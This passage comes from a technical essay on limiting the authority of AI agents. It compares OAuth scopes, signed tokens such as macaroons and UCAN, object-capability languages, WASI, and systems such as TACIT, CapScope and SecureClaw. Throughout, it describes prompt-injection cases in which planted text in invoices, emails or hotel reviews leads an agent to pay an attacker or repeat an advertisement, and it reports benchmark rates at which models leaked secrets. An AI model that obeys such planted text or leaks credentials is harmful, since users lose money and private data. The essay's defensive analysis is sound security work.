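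A client that requests a token with two scopes for two services is asking for both scopes at both services, even if it needs only one scope at each. Revoking the original token also doesn't necessarily invalidate the token issued in exchange for it, because the standard treats the exchange as a one-time event and leaves it to each deployment to link the two.

Sender-constrained tokens protect against theft. The authorization server ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the client has to prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. This doesn't stop a misled agent from making harmful requests, because the agent's own software will sign them. MCP's July 2026 rules still have clients send tokens as bearer tokens.

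Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, combine these mechanisms for agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) distinguishes the client application, the person who authorized the action and the agent that carries it out. It also applies sender constraints the same way across several kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest, and by September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft.

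With all of these in place, a token can name one object, and an agent can get a new token for each task, delegate it with a record of the delegation, and let it expire separately. The agent still has to send the issuer a network request for every narrower token, and it can get one only if the issuer supports the distinction the agent wants to make.

### One token, narrowed twice

Macaroons, which researchers at Google described in 2014, are tokens whose holder can narrow what they permit without contacting the issuer. Suppose the mail service gives the assistant's software a macaroon for reading the owner's mail. The software restricts it to message 5531 and passes it to an invoice agent. The invoice agent adds a 15:00 expiry and passes it to a small program that extracts the amount due.

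Each version ends in a signature made with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. The mail service makes the first signature with a secret key K, and each signature is the key for the next.

| Who adds the text | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | read the owner's mail | s0 = HMAC(K, text) |
| Assistant's software | only message 5531 | s1 = HMAC(s0, text) |
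| Invoice agent | only before 15:00 | s2 = HMAC(s1, text) |

The extraction program receives the three texts and s2, and presents them to the mail service. The service recomputes all three signatures from K, checks that the last one matches s2, and then checks that the request meets every limit. The program could add a fourth limit, but it couldn't remove the 15:00 limit without s1, which the invoice agent kept.

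Biscuit tokens allow the same two steps but use public-key signatures. A service needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create new ones. Any service can check a Biscuit with the issuer's public key, which can't create tokens. Biscuits express limits in a logic language called Datalog, which allows more complicated conditions.

UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) also identifies the parties. The mail service would sign a statement giving the assistant's key access to the mailbox. The assistant would sign a statement giving the invoice agent's key narrower access, and the invoice agent would sign one giving the extraction program's key even narrower access. The program would present all three statements and sign its request with its own key. The mail service would then check every signature and confirm that no statement grants more access than the one before it.

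After the first narrowing, all three kinds of token resemble capabilities. Each token identifies the message and grants permission to read it, and its holder can restrict it further or pass it on without asking anyone. The original mailbox token is closer to a scope, because the message number is still a separate argument.

Signed tokens differ from object capabilities because a token is data, so Miller's rules for how references spread don't limit who can get hold of it. A macaroon or an ordinary Biscuit can't be forged, but it is a bearer secret, so anyone who copies it can use it. It can leak through a log, an email or, if it enters a model's context, anything the model writes. A thief who copies a UCAN chain also needs the last holder's key to use it, but that holder can still lend out its access by making requests for somebody else and sending back the results.

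### Who acted

Supporters of identity-based systems object that it is hard to tell who acted when programs can pass references freely. In the macaroon example, the mail service receives a valid token from a program it has no record of. The service can read the token's limits, but it can't tell who added them or how many programs have held the token. If the contents of message 5531 turn up on a public website, the firm can't tell from the token whether the assistant, the invoice agent or the extraction program leaked them.

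MCP's rules for handles follow the identity view. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Under MCP's guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and they should check that it belongs to the user identified by the token. In a pure capability system, holding an unguessable handle to the cart would be enough to use it. MCP's rule is sensible because the handle passes through many places where it could leak.

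Supporters of capabilities can reply that identities also blur who acted. When an agent uses its owner's session, the log records the owner as the actor, even if planted text caused the payment. Dissanayaka, who favours OAuth, acknowledges that it captures the user's consent once, and that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. The log can then prove that the user approved a scope, but not that she wanted the action. A ban on passing tokens also doesn't stop one agent from making requests for another, and the log then records the wrong agent.

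A capability system can also keep better records than the macaroon example suggests. If each recipient gets a separate token or reference, the log can show which recipient's was used. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), each agent signs the authority it passes on, and a gateway checks the whole chain before a tool runs. But this gives up some of the freedom to pass references around, because each token works only for a particular agent in a particular session, and a policy has to allow each kind of handover.

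Token exchange can record a similar chain, although services may use only the current actor, not earlier ones, in access decisions. The main difference is that in token exchange the authorization server approves each handover, so a company can refuse one before it happens, but agents can't delegate when that server is unreachable. With UCAN, each holder signs the handover to the next, and the service receives the record of these handovers only with the final request.

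## The case for object capabilities

A service enforces the limits in a signed token when a request arrives. Object capabilities set limits earlier, inside the software that runs the agent, where each part can use only the things it holds references to. Supporters want authority to work this way everywhere, so that an agent given few references can do little, even when planted text has misled it.

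Miller makes the case with the card game Solitaire. The game has to draw in its window, receive the user's clicks and write her score to a file she picks. On an ordinary computer it can also delete her files, or search her email and sell what it finds. If she runs it with almost no access, it can't save her score. A sandbox with fixed rules can give it an intermediate level of access, but Miller objects that people often don't know in advance what a program will need, and that its needs change as it runs. He wants programs to receive authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case".

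Two Unix commands for copying a file show what he means. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the program cp receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes them to the program cat, which needs no other access. (Unix in fact runs both programs with all her access, so cat's smaller need protects nobody there.)

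Granting access as part of the request partly answers the objection that nobody knows beforehand what an agent will need. It works for the invoice, since the owner knows which supplier she wants to pay. It works less well for a coding agent that finds halfway through a task that the fault is in a shared settings file, because the developer who made the request didn't know about that file either.

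### What makes a language capability-safe

E is a programming language that Miller and others built around object capabilities. In E, a bank could write the payment object from the invoice example like this:

```
def makePayer(account, supplier, var remaining) {
    def payer {
        to pay(amount) {
            if (amount <= 0 || amount > remaining) {
                throw("not allowed")
            }
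            remaining -= amount
            account.transfer(amount, supplier)
        }
    }
    return payer
}
```

The bank calls makePayer with the owner's account, the supplier and a limit of 1,240 dollars, and gives the resulting payer to the assistant's software. The payer has one operation, pay. A request for 12,400 dollars fails because it exceeds the limit. A second payment of 1,240 dollars also fails, because the first used up the limit.

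The limit holds only if the language leaves no way around the payer. Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to write and run code. If that code could forge a reference, it could make one to the owner's account and call transfer directly. It could do the same if the language had a global variable called "bank" that any code could use. And if it could read the payer's private variables, it could get the reference to the account from them. A capability-safe language therefore rules out forged references and powerful globals, and it enforces encapsulation, meaning that other code can use an object only through the operations the object offers.

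Most popular languages let code use resources without being passed a reference to them. In Python, for example, any code can import the module that deletes files. Java's static variables can also give code access to objects it was never passed, so Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, allows static variables only if their contents can never change.

Even in a safe language, references alone don't determine what a program can do. Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which includes what a program can get other objects to do. If Alice may write to the password file and writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file but not permission to access it directly. The assistant likewise has permission only to call the payer, but the payer can access the account. An engineer who looked only at the references would have to assume that the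 assistant might empty the account.

To rule that out, she has to read the payer's code. Miller argues that working out a program's exact authority is intractable in general, but that an engineer can find a useful upper limit by combining the references with the known behaviour of a few trusted objects. Capabilities therefore move trust from a language model to a dozen lines of code, which still have to be right. Without the check for negative amounts, the assistant could ask to pay minus 5,000 dollars and raise its own limit. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) gives a formal logic for proving that objects like the payer protect their private state from unknown code.

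Miller's distinction also matters when agents can talk to each other. If the assistant can message a second agent that has full access to the bank and does what it is asked, the assistant effectively has full access too, however few references it holds.

Miller recommends narrowing authority at several levels at once, and he expects the reductions to multiply. Suppose an assistant can reach a tenth of its owner's resources, and the part that reads invoices can reach a tenth of those. A fault in the invoice reader then exposes a hundredth of the owner's resources, rather than the tenth it would expose if the only protection were a single sandbox around the whole assistant.

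### JavaScript and references between machines

E has few users, so later developers tried to get the same properties from a language that people already know. Hardened JavaScript restricts ordinary JavaScript in two main ways. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that no code can, for example, replace the standard function for adding an item to a list with one that also copies the item elsewhere. It also lets a program run other code in a compartment, which has its own global variables. Code in a compartment can't reach the network or the disk unless the compartment's creator gave it the means to do so.

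Programmers must also freeze their own objects before sharing them. Otherwise, code that receives a payer could replace its pay operation, and another part of the program would call the replacement. Some existing libraries stop working because they try to modify the frozen built-in objects. The open-source Endo project develops Hardened JavaScript, and its Familiar prototype applies object capabilities to agents.

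References can also point to objects on other machines. E groups objects into units called vats, each with its own queue of incoming messages. An object can call another in the same vat directly. When it sends a message to an object in a different vat, it immediately receives a promise, a stand-in for the answer, and carries on without waiting. When the vats are on different machines, cryptography keeps outsiders from forging references. Miller concedes that some rules of the model can't be enforced between machines that can't rely on each other to follow them, since nobody outside a machine that breaks the rules can control how the programs on it share what they hold.

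OCapN (Object-Capability Network) is an effort to give different systems a common protocol for such references. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, a developer writing as serefayar proposes giving each agent its own vat. The agent would receive its outside references at creation, and its planner, memory and tool adapters would be separate objects inside the vat. To hand a task to another agent, it would pass on one of its references or a weaker version of one. Unlike in token exchange, no central server would have to approve the handover.

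The proposal includes no implementation or test, and its author acknowledges the drawbacks. OCapN is hard to learn, few organizations use it, and its tools are immature. A firm also has to design its system around OCapN from the start, whereas it can add a consent prompt or a classifier to an existing agent.

### WebAssembly components and WASI

WebAssembly avoids the need for a new language because it is a format for compiled programs that compilers can produce from C, Rust, Python and many other languages. A separate program called a runtime executes the code and confines it to its own memory. C code can still forge a pointer, but the pointer can't reach anything outside that memory.

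A WebAssembly component also carries a typed list of the functions it needs from outside, its imports, and the functions it offers, its exports. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a set of standard imports for things like files, clocks and network connections. Suppose a firm wants to run a small component that finds the amount due in an invoice:

1. The host, which is the software that will run the component, reads the list of imports before any code runs. If the list includes network access, the firm can ask why an invoice reader needs it.
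2. The host supplies only the imports it is willing to grant. WASI's *Security* explains that a component without a network import can't open a connection, even if the host itself can.
3. The host opens the invoice and passes the component a handle to it. The handle has a type, so the component can't use a file handle as a network connection.
4. The component reads the invoice through the handle and returns the amount. It can't make up a handle to another file, because it can get one only from a party that already has it.

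Some imports work without a handle. A function that returns the current time, for example, doesn't need one if there is only one clock. WASI's design principles accept such functions as capabilities because the host can still withhold them or substitute its own, but advise using them sparingly.

The latest version, WASI 0.3.0, came out on 11 June 2026 and moves network access into this second group. In WASI 0.2, a component had to pass a network handle to each function that opened a connection or looked up a domain name. WASI 0.3 removes the handle, and the host grants network access to the component as a whole. Programmers no longer have to pass the handle through their code, but a developer who wants one part of a program to connect and another to stay offline probably has to split them into two components.

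The Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* describes the new version as stable, although the component model it is built on has not reached a stable version 1.0. The protection also depends on the runtime. According to the documentation of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript runtime, programs can escape the file restrictions in its implementation of WASI.

Microsoft's Wassette hosts agent tools this way. According to *Introducing Wassette* (2025), it lets an agent download WebAssembly components and presents their exported functions as MCP tools. It runs the components on the widely used Wasmtime runtime, and each starts with no access to files or the network. Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* describes the risk that someone who manipulates an agent can use the combined access of its tools. Limiting each tool to one folder or website reduces that access.

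Wassette's grants are narrower than a single sandbox around the agent, but they aren't references to particular objects. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes them as "allow/deny lists" of file paths and network addresses, which apply to a component on every call. A payment tool that could connect only to the bank could still pay 1,240 dollars to the attacker, because the model would supply the account number. Preventing that would require building the tool around an object like the payer.

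*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools and start other agents. A new tool expands what an agent can request but not what it can affect, because every action on an outside resource needs a matching capability, and a user's approval can't substitute for a missing one. Zhang's own evaluation found no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, but it covered only 33 tasks, plus 42 runs with a real model. Each capability names its holder, which makes it closer to UCAN's signed statements than to E's references.

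### How TACIT checks an agent's code

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a capability-safe language with agents. Their system, TACIT, comes from the Swiss university EPFL. The agent writes short Scala programs and sends them to TACIT instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT is an MCP server, so it works with existing agents without modification to the agents. The Scala compiler checks each program, and TACIT runs only those that pass.

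The check relies on an experimental feature of Scala 3 called capture checking, which adds to a value's type a list of the capabilities the value can use. For example, a function that takes some text and writes it to a file f has this type:

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

"String" means the function takes text, "Unit" means it returns nothing useful, and the braces show that it uses f. If the braces are empty, the function is pure, so it can calculate a result but can't write a file, send a message or change anything else outside itself.

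TACIT uses pure functions to let an agent work with secrets it never sees. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the agent relies on a model that an outside company runs in the cloud:

1. The agent writes code that reads the contract. The file is in a folder that somebody has marked as classified, so TACIT returns its text inside a wrapper.
2. The code passes the wrapped text to another model, which the user trusts and runs locally. That model has no tools, and its summary comes back wrapped as well.
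3. The code prints the summary. The user sees it on her screen, but the agent receives only the word "Classified" and four asterisks.

The agent can also apply its own functions to the wrapped text, for instance to count the words, but they must be pure. If a function also copies the text to an ordinary file, its type includes that file, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs. Text planted in the contract could still produce a misleading summary, but the model that reads it has no tools to act on it.

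A sandbox would have trouble with this leak, because it has to let the agent both read the contract and contact its cloud model.

TACIT's "safe mode" bans Scala features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked conversions between types. Unlike Miller's model, TACIT allows some global capabilities, on the grounds that a function's type shows when it uses one. An error message could leak a secret, but banning errors altogether would be impractical, so TACIT turns each error into an ordinary value while the program runs and can wrap it like any other value.

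### Whether TACIT kept secrets

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which required the secret files, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. In another 11 tasks, a malicious user asked for the secrets, five times outright and six times under a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model therefore had 131 trials with the wrapper and 131 without it. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

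| Model and trials | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 131** | **100%** | **98.5%** |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| **MiniMax M2.5, all 131** | **100%** | **91.6%** |

Claude leaked secrets in two trials without the wrapper and MiniMax in 11, but neither leaked any with it. The wrapper made little difference on injections (zero trials for Claude and three for MiniMax) because both models resisted nearly all of them without it. Most of the difference came from the malicious requests, of which there were only 11.

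Odersky and colleagues also designed the test to measure the one property their types enforce, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as intended. A sandbox that hid the secret folder would presumably have scored 100 percent too, but an agent in it couldn't have summarised a confidential incident report or removed the names from employee reviews. Agents using TACIT did both. With the wrapper, MiniMax completed 90 percent of the ordinary tasks and Claude 99.2 percent. Without it, Claude completed only 83.3 percent, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time, so the types may not explain the difference.

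AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, is a more independent test. It covers banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. TACIT blocked all 963 injection attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and all but one of 963 against OpenAI's o4-mini-high. In the exception, a user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted line.

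Odersky and colleagues blame AgentDojo's scoring, which looks for matching text, and say that their types did not fail here because the agent was allowed to show reviews to the user. That is a fair point, but the attacker still got an advertisement in front of the user, in an answer from an assistant she trusts, and no rule about capabilities would enable the agent to recognize that the review was fake.

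The comparison doesn't include the same models without a defence, so it can't show how many of these attacks TACIT itself stopped. It does include CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks where data came from while a program runs. CaMeL also let through just one attack. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task completion rates comparable, which seems generous to TACIT. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks in all four areas, including 53 percent of the office tasks against CaMeL's 81 percent. With Gemini, TACIT completed more tasks in banking and far more in travel, where CaMeL completed only 1.4 percent.

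### Whether agents can work in typed code

Few people would switch their agents from making tool calls to writing Scala if the agents then did much worse. Odersky and colleagues compared the two methods on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Scala with TACIT's approach |
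|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | tau2-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | tau2-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | tau2-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | tau2-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | tau2-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | tau2-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Writing typed code evidently hinders these models little. Agents did slightly better with Scala in all six customer service comparisons and slightly worse on software, where they solved 125 problems with it and 130 without it. The compiler rejected some of their programs, but on tau2-bench at most 8 percent of programs needed another attempt, and one or two retries were usually enough.

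However, tau2-bench doesn't test whether agents can work with narrow references. In the airline tasks, the Scala function for cancelling a reservation takes a reservation number as text, so the agent can pass any number, as in an ordinary tool call. Odersky and colleagues attribute the small gains to clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages, not to capabilities.

Setting up TACIT seems to take a moderate amount of work. Its reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer service area needed a few hundred more to describe its tools. Somebody also has to decide which folders are classified, and the wrapper doesn't protect secrets stored outside them.

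Even a correct setup leaves some gaps. The types don't check whether an operation makes sense, so if TACIT offered a payment function that took an account number, the agent could still pay the attacker. They also don't prevent leaks through side channels, which reveal information indirectly. If a pure function took longer when a password began with "a", the agent could learn that letter by timing the function. Researchers have used computers to check proofs of the basic theory behind capture checking, but they haven't yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides the intended guarantees.

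External commands are a bigger gap for coding agents. When the agent's code starts a program such as git, that program runs outside Scala, so the compiler can't track what it does. TACIT can only limit the agent to a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. Coding agents run such commands all the time to build and test software, so much of their work would still depend on the sandbox.

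## Keeping references unforgeable inside a model's context

A compiler like TACIT's can stop an agent's code from forging a reference, but the model that writes the code handles only text. It can repeat any text it has read and make up new text, so if a particular string were enough to use the owner's bank account, the model could pass it to a stranger or produce it by accident. An agent's capabilities therefore must be impossible to guess, and the model must not be able to create them just by writing.

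In the invoice example, the software around the model held the only payment reference, so the model only had to give an amount. An agent that works with twenty files and five payees also has to specify which file or payee to use, and it can do that only in text.

### Protected memory, random strings and private tables

Operating systems have three established ways to stop programs from forging capabilities. One is to keep capabilities in memory that the program can't write to. The Plessey System 250, a British computer from 1969, kept them in separate memory segments. IBM's System/38, from 1978, instead marked each capability with an extra bit that only privileged instructions could set. An ordinary program could write the same pattern of bits, but the machine would not treat it as a capability without the mark.

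Text from trusted software and text from the model look the same in a model's context, so nothing there marks a reference as genuine. An agent's protected memory therefore has to be outside the context. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, in which the host keeps a separate store of permissions for each coding agent. The model can't read or change this store, and the host checks each tool call against the store of the agent that made it. The model still refers to files by their paths, so Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor rather than an object-capability system.

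Another protection is to put a long random number in each capability. *Using Sparse Capabilities in a Distributed Operating System* (Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse, 1986) describes Amoeba, a system in which programs keep capabilities in their own memory. Each capability contains the address of a server, the number of an object on it, the permitted operations and a 48-bit random number. In the simplest version, the server accepts the capability if the random number matches the one in its records. Programs can copy capabilities and send them to each other, but can forge one only by guessing its random number. An agent can use random strings with any tool that accepts text, because the model copies the string into its tool call.

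The remaining protection is a private table, as in Dennis and Van Horn's C-list or Unix file descriptors, where a program refers to each entry only by its number. An agent's host could keep a table in which entry 1 is the object that pays the supplier and entry 2 is the invoice. The model would then call "pay" with the number 1 and an amount. Anyone can guess the number 1, but this does no harm because the host looks it up only for this agent, in a table that contains only things the agent may use.

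### The odds of guessing a handle

A random string used in this way is a handle, an opaque identifier that trusted software turns into access. Suppose there are N valid handles, each made of k random bits. There are 2^k possible strings, so a single guess finds a valid handle with probability N / 2^k. The probability that at least one of q guesses succeeds is at most

q × N / 2^k.

The table gives this limit for a thousand valid handles and a billion guesses. The 120-bit row matches the minimum that W3C, the web's main standards body, recommends in *Good Practices for Capability URLs* for links that give access to anyone who has them.

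| Random bits | Chance that any guess succeeds |
|---|---|
| 48 (Amoeba) | about 1 in 280 |
| 120 (W3C's minimum) | about 8 in 10^25 |
| 128 | about 3 in 10^27 |

Amoeba's 48 bits were reasonable for the computers of its time. *Distributed Systems* (Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, 1994) estimates that trying every value at two milliseconds a guess would take about 6,300 years, though this rounds the number of values down to 10^14, and the exact number gives nearly 18,000 years. But a billion guesses at that speed take only 23 days, and an attacker who would accept any of a thousand objects has a real chance of finding one in that time. Using 128 bits makes guessing infeasible.

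The bound holds only if trusted software generates the handles at random. Predictable handles like "invoice-42" are easy to guess even when they are long. The server also has to answer every wrong guess the same way, because a reply that revealed how much of the guess was right would let an attacker find the handle piece by piece.

Random strings also protect against references that a model makes up. A made-up 128-bit handle will almost certainly cause an error, while a made-up table index may well match a valid but unintended entry.

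### How handles leak

Making a handle longer doesn't protect it once someone else has a copy. W3C lists many ways secret web links leak. They appear in server logs and browser histories, and people can read them off a screen during a presentation. When a page loads an image from another site, the browser may send that site the page's address. W3C says these leaks happen because the designers of web addresses never meant them to contain secrets, so most software doesn't treat them as sensitive.

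Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that a model can reveal a credential in its context by summarising or paraphrasing it, or by putting it in a tool argument or a log. A secret can also leak without any mistake by the model. *SlotGuard* (2026) explains that agents append tool results to later turns, so a secret that a tool returned once can be sent repeatedly to the company that runs the model, even though the user never typed it. If the agent saves notes to a memory file, the secret can also turn up in a later session.

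Checking only the agent's final answer would miss most of these leaks. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran undefended agents on AgentLeak, a benchmark that measures whether groups of agents leak private data. When the agents were attacked, private data appeared in the final answer in 33 percent of scenarios, in shared memory in 52 percent and in messages between agents in 93 percent. AgentLeak measures leaks of private data rather than handles, but a handle in the same context could leak through the same channels.

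Some hosts try to mask secrets in tool results before the model reads them. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Hermes Agent masks anything shaped like a key, except for the first six and last four characters. OpenClaw masks passwords inside web addresses and some signed tokens. OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing in tool results. (Claude Code's credential placeholders are a separate feature that the user has to set up.)

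Masking strings that match known patterns can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. It also makes a handle useless to the agent, because the model can't copy a string it never received. *SlotGuard* therefore replaces each sensitive value with a placeholder that shows the value's type. The model can use the placeholder in a tool call, and trusted software on the user's computer puts the real value back before the call runs.

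### What a private table protects against

The placeholder works like an index into a private table. A stranger who reads "entry 1" in a public log can't use it to reach the object, because only the agent's own host can match the number to that object. In the stranger's table, entry 1 is some other object or doesn't exist.

Random handles can have the same protection if the host ties them to a session. In CapSeal, a trusted program called a broker holds the credentials, and the agent gets a handle for a particular kind of request. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so another process can't use a copied handle. Each call also needs a new sequence number and a recent timestamp, which stops an attacker from resending a recorded call. The broker adds the credential to the outgoing request and removes any credentials that the service repeats in its reply.

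*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product built on this idea. The agent's code specified a connector by name, and the vault made the authenticated request without giving the code a reusable credential. Sites that the connector wasn't meant for received no credential. The test covered only read requests in one configuration, and it left open how to decide which of the agent's actions to allow.

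An attacker doesn't need a copy of a handle if he can get the agent to use it. Suppose an assistant's private table has payment objects for five suppliers, and text planted in an invoice tells the assistant to pay through entry 4. If the assistant complies, the host makes the payment, because the call comes from the right agent in the right session and entry 4 is valid. The table stops the model from using anything outside it but not from choosing the wrong entry, so it should contain only the entries the task needs.

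### SecureClaw's reference IDs

SecureClaw uses random handles, which Ma and Schmid call reference IDs, to keep private data out of an agent's context. In their example, an agent forwards an invoice for approval:

1. A tool fetches the invoice. A trusted gateway stores it and gives the agent a reference ID with a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date.
2. The agent proposes to send the invoice to a particular approver, using the ID to refer to it.
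3. The gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session. A policy engine then approves or refuses this exact request.
4. A separate program, the executor, checks that the approval is recent, unused and matches the request. It then replaces the ID with the real invoice and sends it. If the agent has changed the recipient since the approval, the executor refuses.

Nobody can recover the invoice from the ID alone, because the ID is not an encrypted copy of it. The gateway also records who may use the ID, in which session, for which destinations and until when.

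Ma and Schmid prove that if the agent receives only IDs and harmless details such as the type of data, an attacker who completely controls it learns nothing more about the stored data unless he guesses a valid ID. The guessing bound above limits the chance of that. If the gateway generates the IDs with a cryptographic function such as HMAC, the proof adds a small term for the chance of telling the function's output from true randomness. The proof assumes that every sensitive read goes through the gateway, that the gateway recognises which fields are sensitive, and that nobody has compromised the trusted programs.

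But the proof covers only agents that receive no summaries, and the benchmark agents received them. A summary could include up to eight items from a list and 512 characters from each text field. Ma and Schmid tested how much this reveals with 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret detail. The summaries differed in 35 pairs. Changing a sender's email address did not change the summary, because the gateway replaces addresses with placeholders. Changing the first 512 characters of a message always did. A summary of the tampered mail in the invoice example could therefore still contain the attacker's planted line.

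On AgentLeak, SecureClaw nonetheless stopped nearly all the leaks. Of 496 attacked scenarios, private data appeared in messages between agents in one, in the final answer in 15 and in shared memory in none. Another system, Faramesh, controls which actions an agent may take but leaves the raw data in its context, and data leaked exactly as often as with no defence.

A smaller experiment supports the conclusion that the reference IDs kept private data from leaking. Ma and Schmid switched off parts of SecureClaw in 24 attacked scenarios. Without reference IDs, private data reached other agents in five scenarios and shared memory in two. With the IDs but without the executor's checks, which are meant to stop unauthorized actions, it reached neither.

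The main weakness is probably the assumption that the gateway recognises every sensitive field. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1 percent of them at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios, and at 20 percent they leaked in 85. An automatic detector that classifies fields by name and type found 99.2 percent of the sensitive fields, but because a task can have many fields, it found every sensitive field in only 879 of 996 tasks. Marking too many fields did little harm in their tests, so a firm should mark any field it is unsure about.

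SecureClaw's designers ran the comparisons, mostly on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. SecureClaw also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed on AgentDojo, from 70 percent without a defence to 61 percent.

### Credentials in the Turn language

A programming language can come closer to the System/38's marked memory. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a language for agents that has a special type of value called Identity. A program that needs the payment service Stripe requests an Identity for "stripe" and receives a value containing only that name. When the program uses the value in a web request, the software running the program finds the real token and adds it to the request.

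Turn doesn't let a program convert an Identity to text, save it as data or pass it to a tool that prints its input. The model can write the words "identity stripe", but this produces only text, not an Identity, just as an ordinary program on the System/38 could write a capability's bits but not its mark.

Kizito reports four tests of this design, and Turn passed all of them. In the two tests of secrecy, displaying the value printed only a label with the provider's name, and the program's memory contained the name but not the token. Another test confirmed that Turn treats a model's answers as uncertain but not an Identity. The last confirmed that two requests for the same provider produce values that share no state.

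These tests show that the software follows its design in four simple cases. Kizito also wanted to know whether the token stays hidden from a hostile program, but in none of the tests does a program or a model try to extract it. The tests also don't check whether the software refuses requests for an Identity. Programs request an Identity by name, so hiding the token achieves little if any program can get an Identity by asking. As with Claude Code's masked credentials, a program that has legitimate access to Stripe can still misuse it.

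### Passing a reference to another agent

An index that works only in one agent's table is safe to leak, but it is also useless to any other agent. To pass a reference on, the host has to translate it. Suppose the assistant asks a bookkeeping agent to pay the supplier:

1. The assistant's model writes a message, "Please pay this invoice", and puts the number 1 in a separate field for references.
2. The host looks up entry 1 in the assistant's table and finds the payment object. If there were no such entry, the host would refuse to send the message.
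3. The host adds the same object, or a weaker version of it, to the bookkeeping agent's table. The first free position is 7.
4. The bookkeeping agent receives the message with the number 7 in the field for references, and can now pay the supplier by calling entry 7.

The assistant can pass on only references it already holds, as Miller's rule for introductions requires. Unix works the same way when one program sends another an open file, and the receiving program gets its own number for that file. Between machines, a protocol such as OCapN keeps tables of references for each connection, and messages identify references by their positions in those tables.

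Where the network hardware offers no protection, Amoeba encrypts its random-number capabilities before sending them. Each pair of machines has its own keys, and the sender uses the key for the receiving machine. If an intruder copies an encrypted capability and sends it from his own machine, the server decrypts it with the key for the intruder's machine and gets nonsense. This protects capabilities on the network but not in a program's memory, where they are unencrypted, and a random string in a model's context is exposed in the same way.

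CapScope limits the permissions one coding agent can give another when it delegates work. The delegating model's request describes the subtask and, in a separate argument, lists the permissions for the new agent. The host installs only those within the limit for that delegation and drops the rest. An injected instruction can therefore cause the model to request more permissions, but it can't raise the limit.

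Much of this fails when agents exchange only prose. If the assistant writes "pay it through entry 1", entry 1 in the bookkeeping agent's table could be the tax office, and the money would go there even without an attack. If the assistant gives the supplier's name and account number instead, the bookkeeping agent has to use its own access to the bank and becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Planted text that changed the account number would then work again.

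A reference written as a random string still works when it appears in prose, provided the model copies every character correctly. But if anyone who holds the string can use it, it can leak like any bearer token. The host also has no record that the assistant meant to pass anything on.

A host could search the prose for handles and translate any it found, but it couldn't distinguish passing on a reference from only mentioning one. An attacker could plant text instructing the assistant to send another agent a list of everything it was working on, and the host would give that agent access to all of it. Putting references in a separate field avoids granting access by accident in this way, although a misled model can still put the wrong references there.

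When agents at two firms communicate by email, they have no common host to do the translation. The sender could use a signed statement, as in UCAN, that is tied to the recipient's key and safe to send as text. But the service that holds the object would have to accept such statements, and most accept only OAuth tokens or their own keys.

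## Whether narrow capabilities stop a confused model

Hardy's solution depends on the customer passing the compiler a reference to the output file. In the invoice example, the attacker only supplies words in an email, and the model matches them to a reference the assistant already holds.

Suppose one of the five suppliers in the assistant's private table is a printing firm called Northgate, and planted text says that Northgate has taken over the debts of the supplier who sent the invoice. If the model acts on this, it will pay Northgate the 1,240 dollars.

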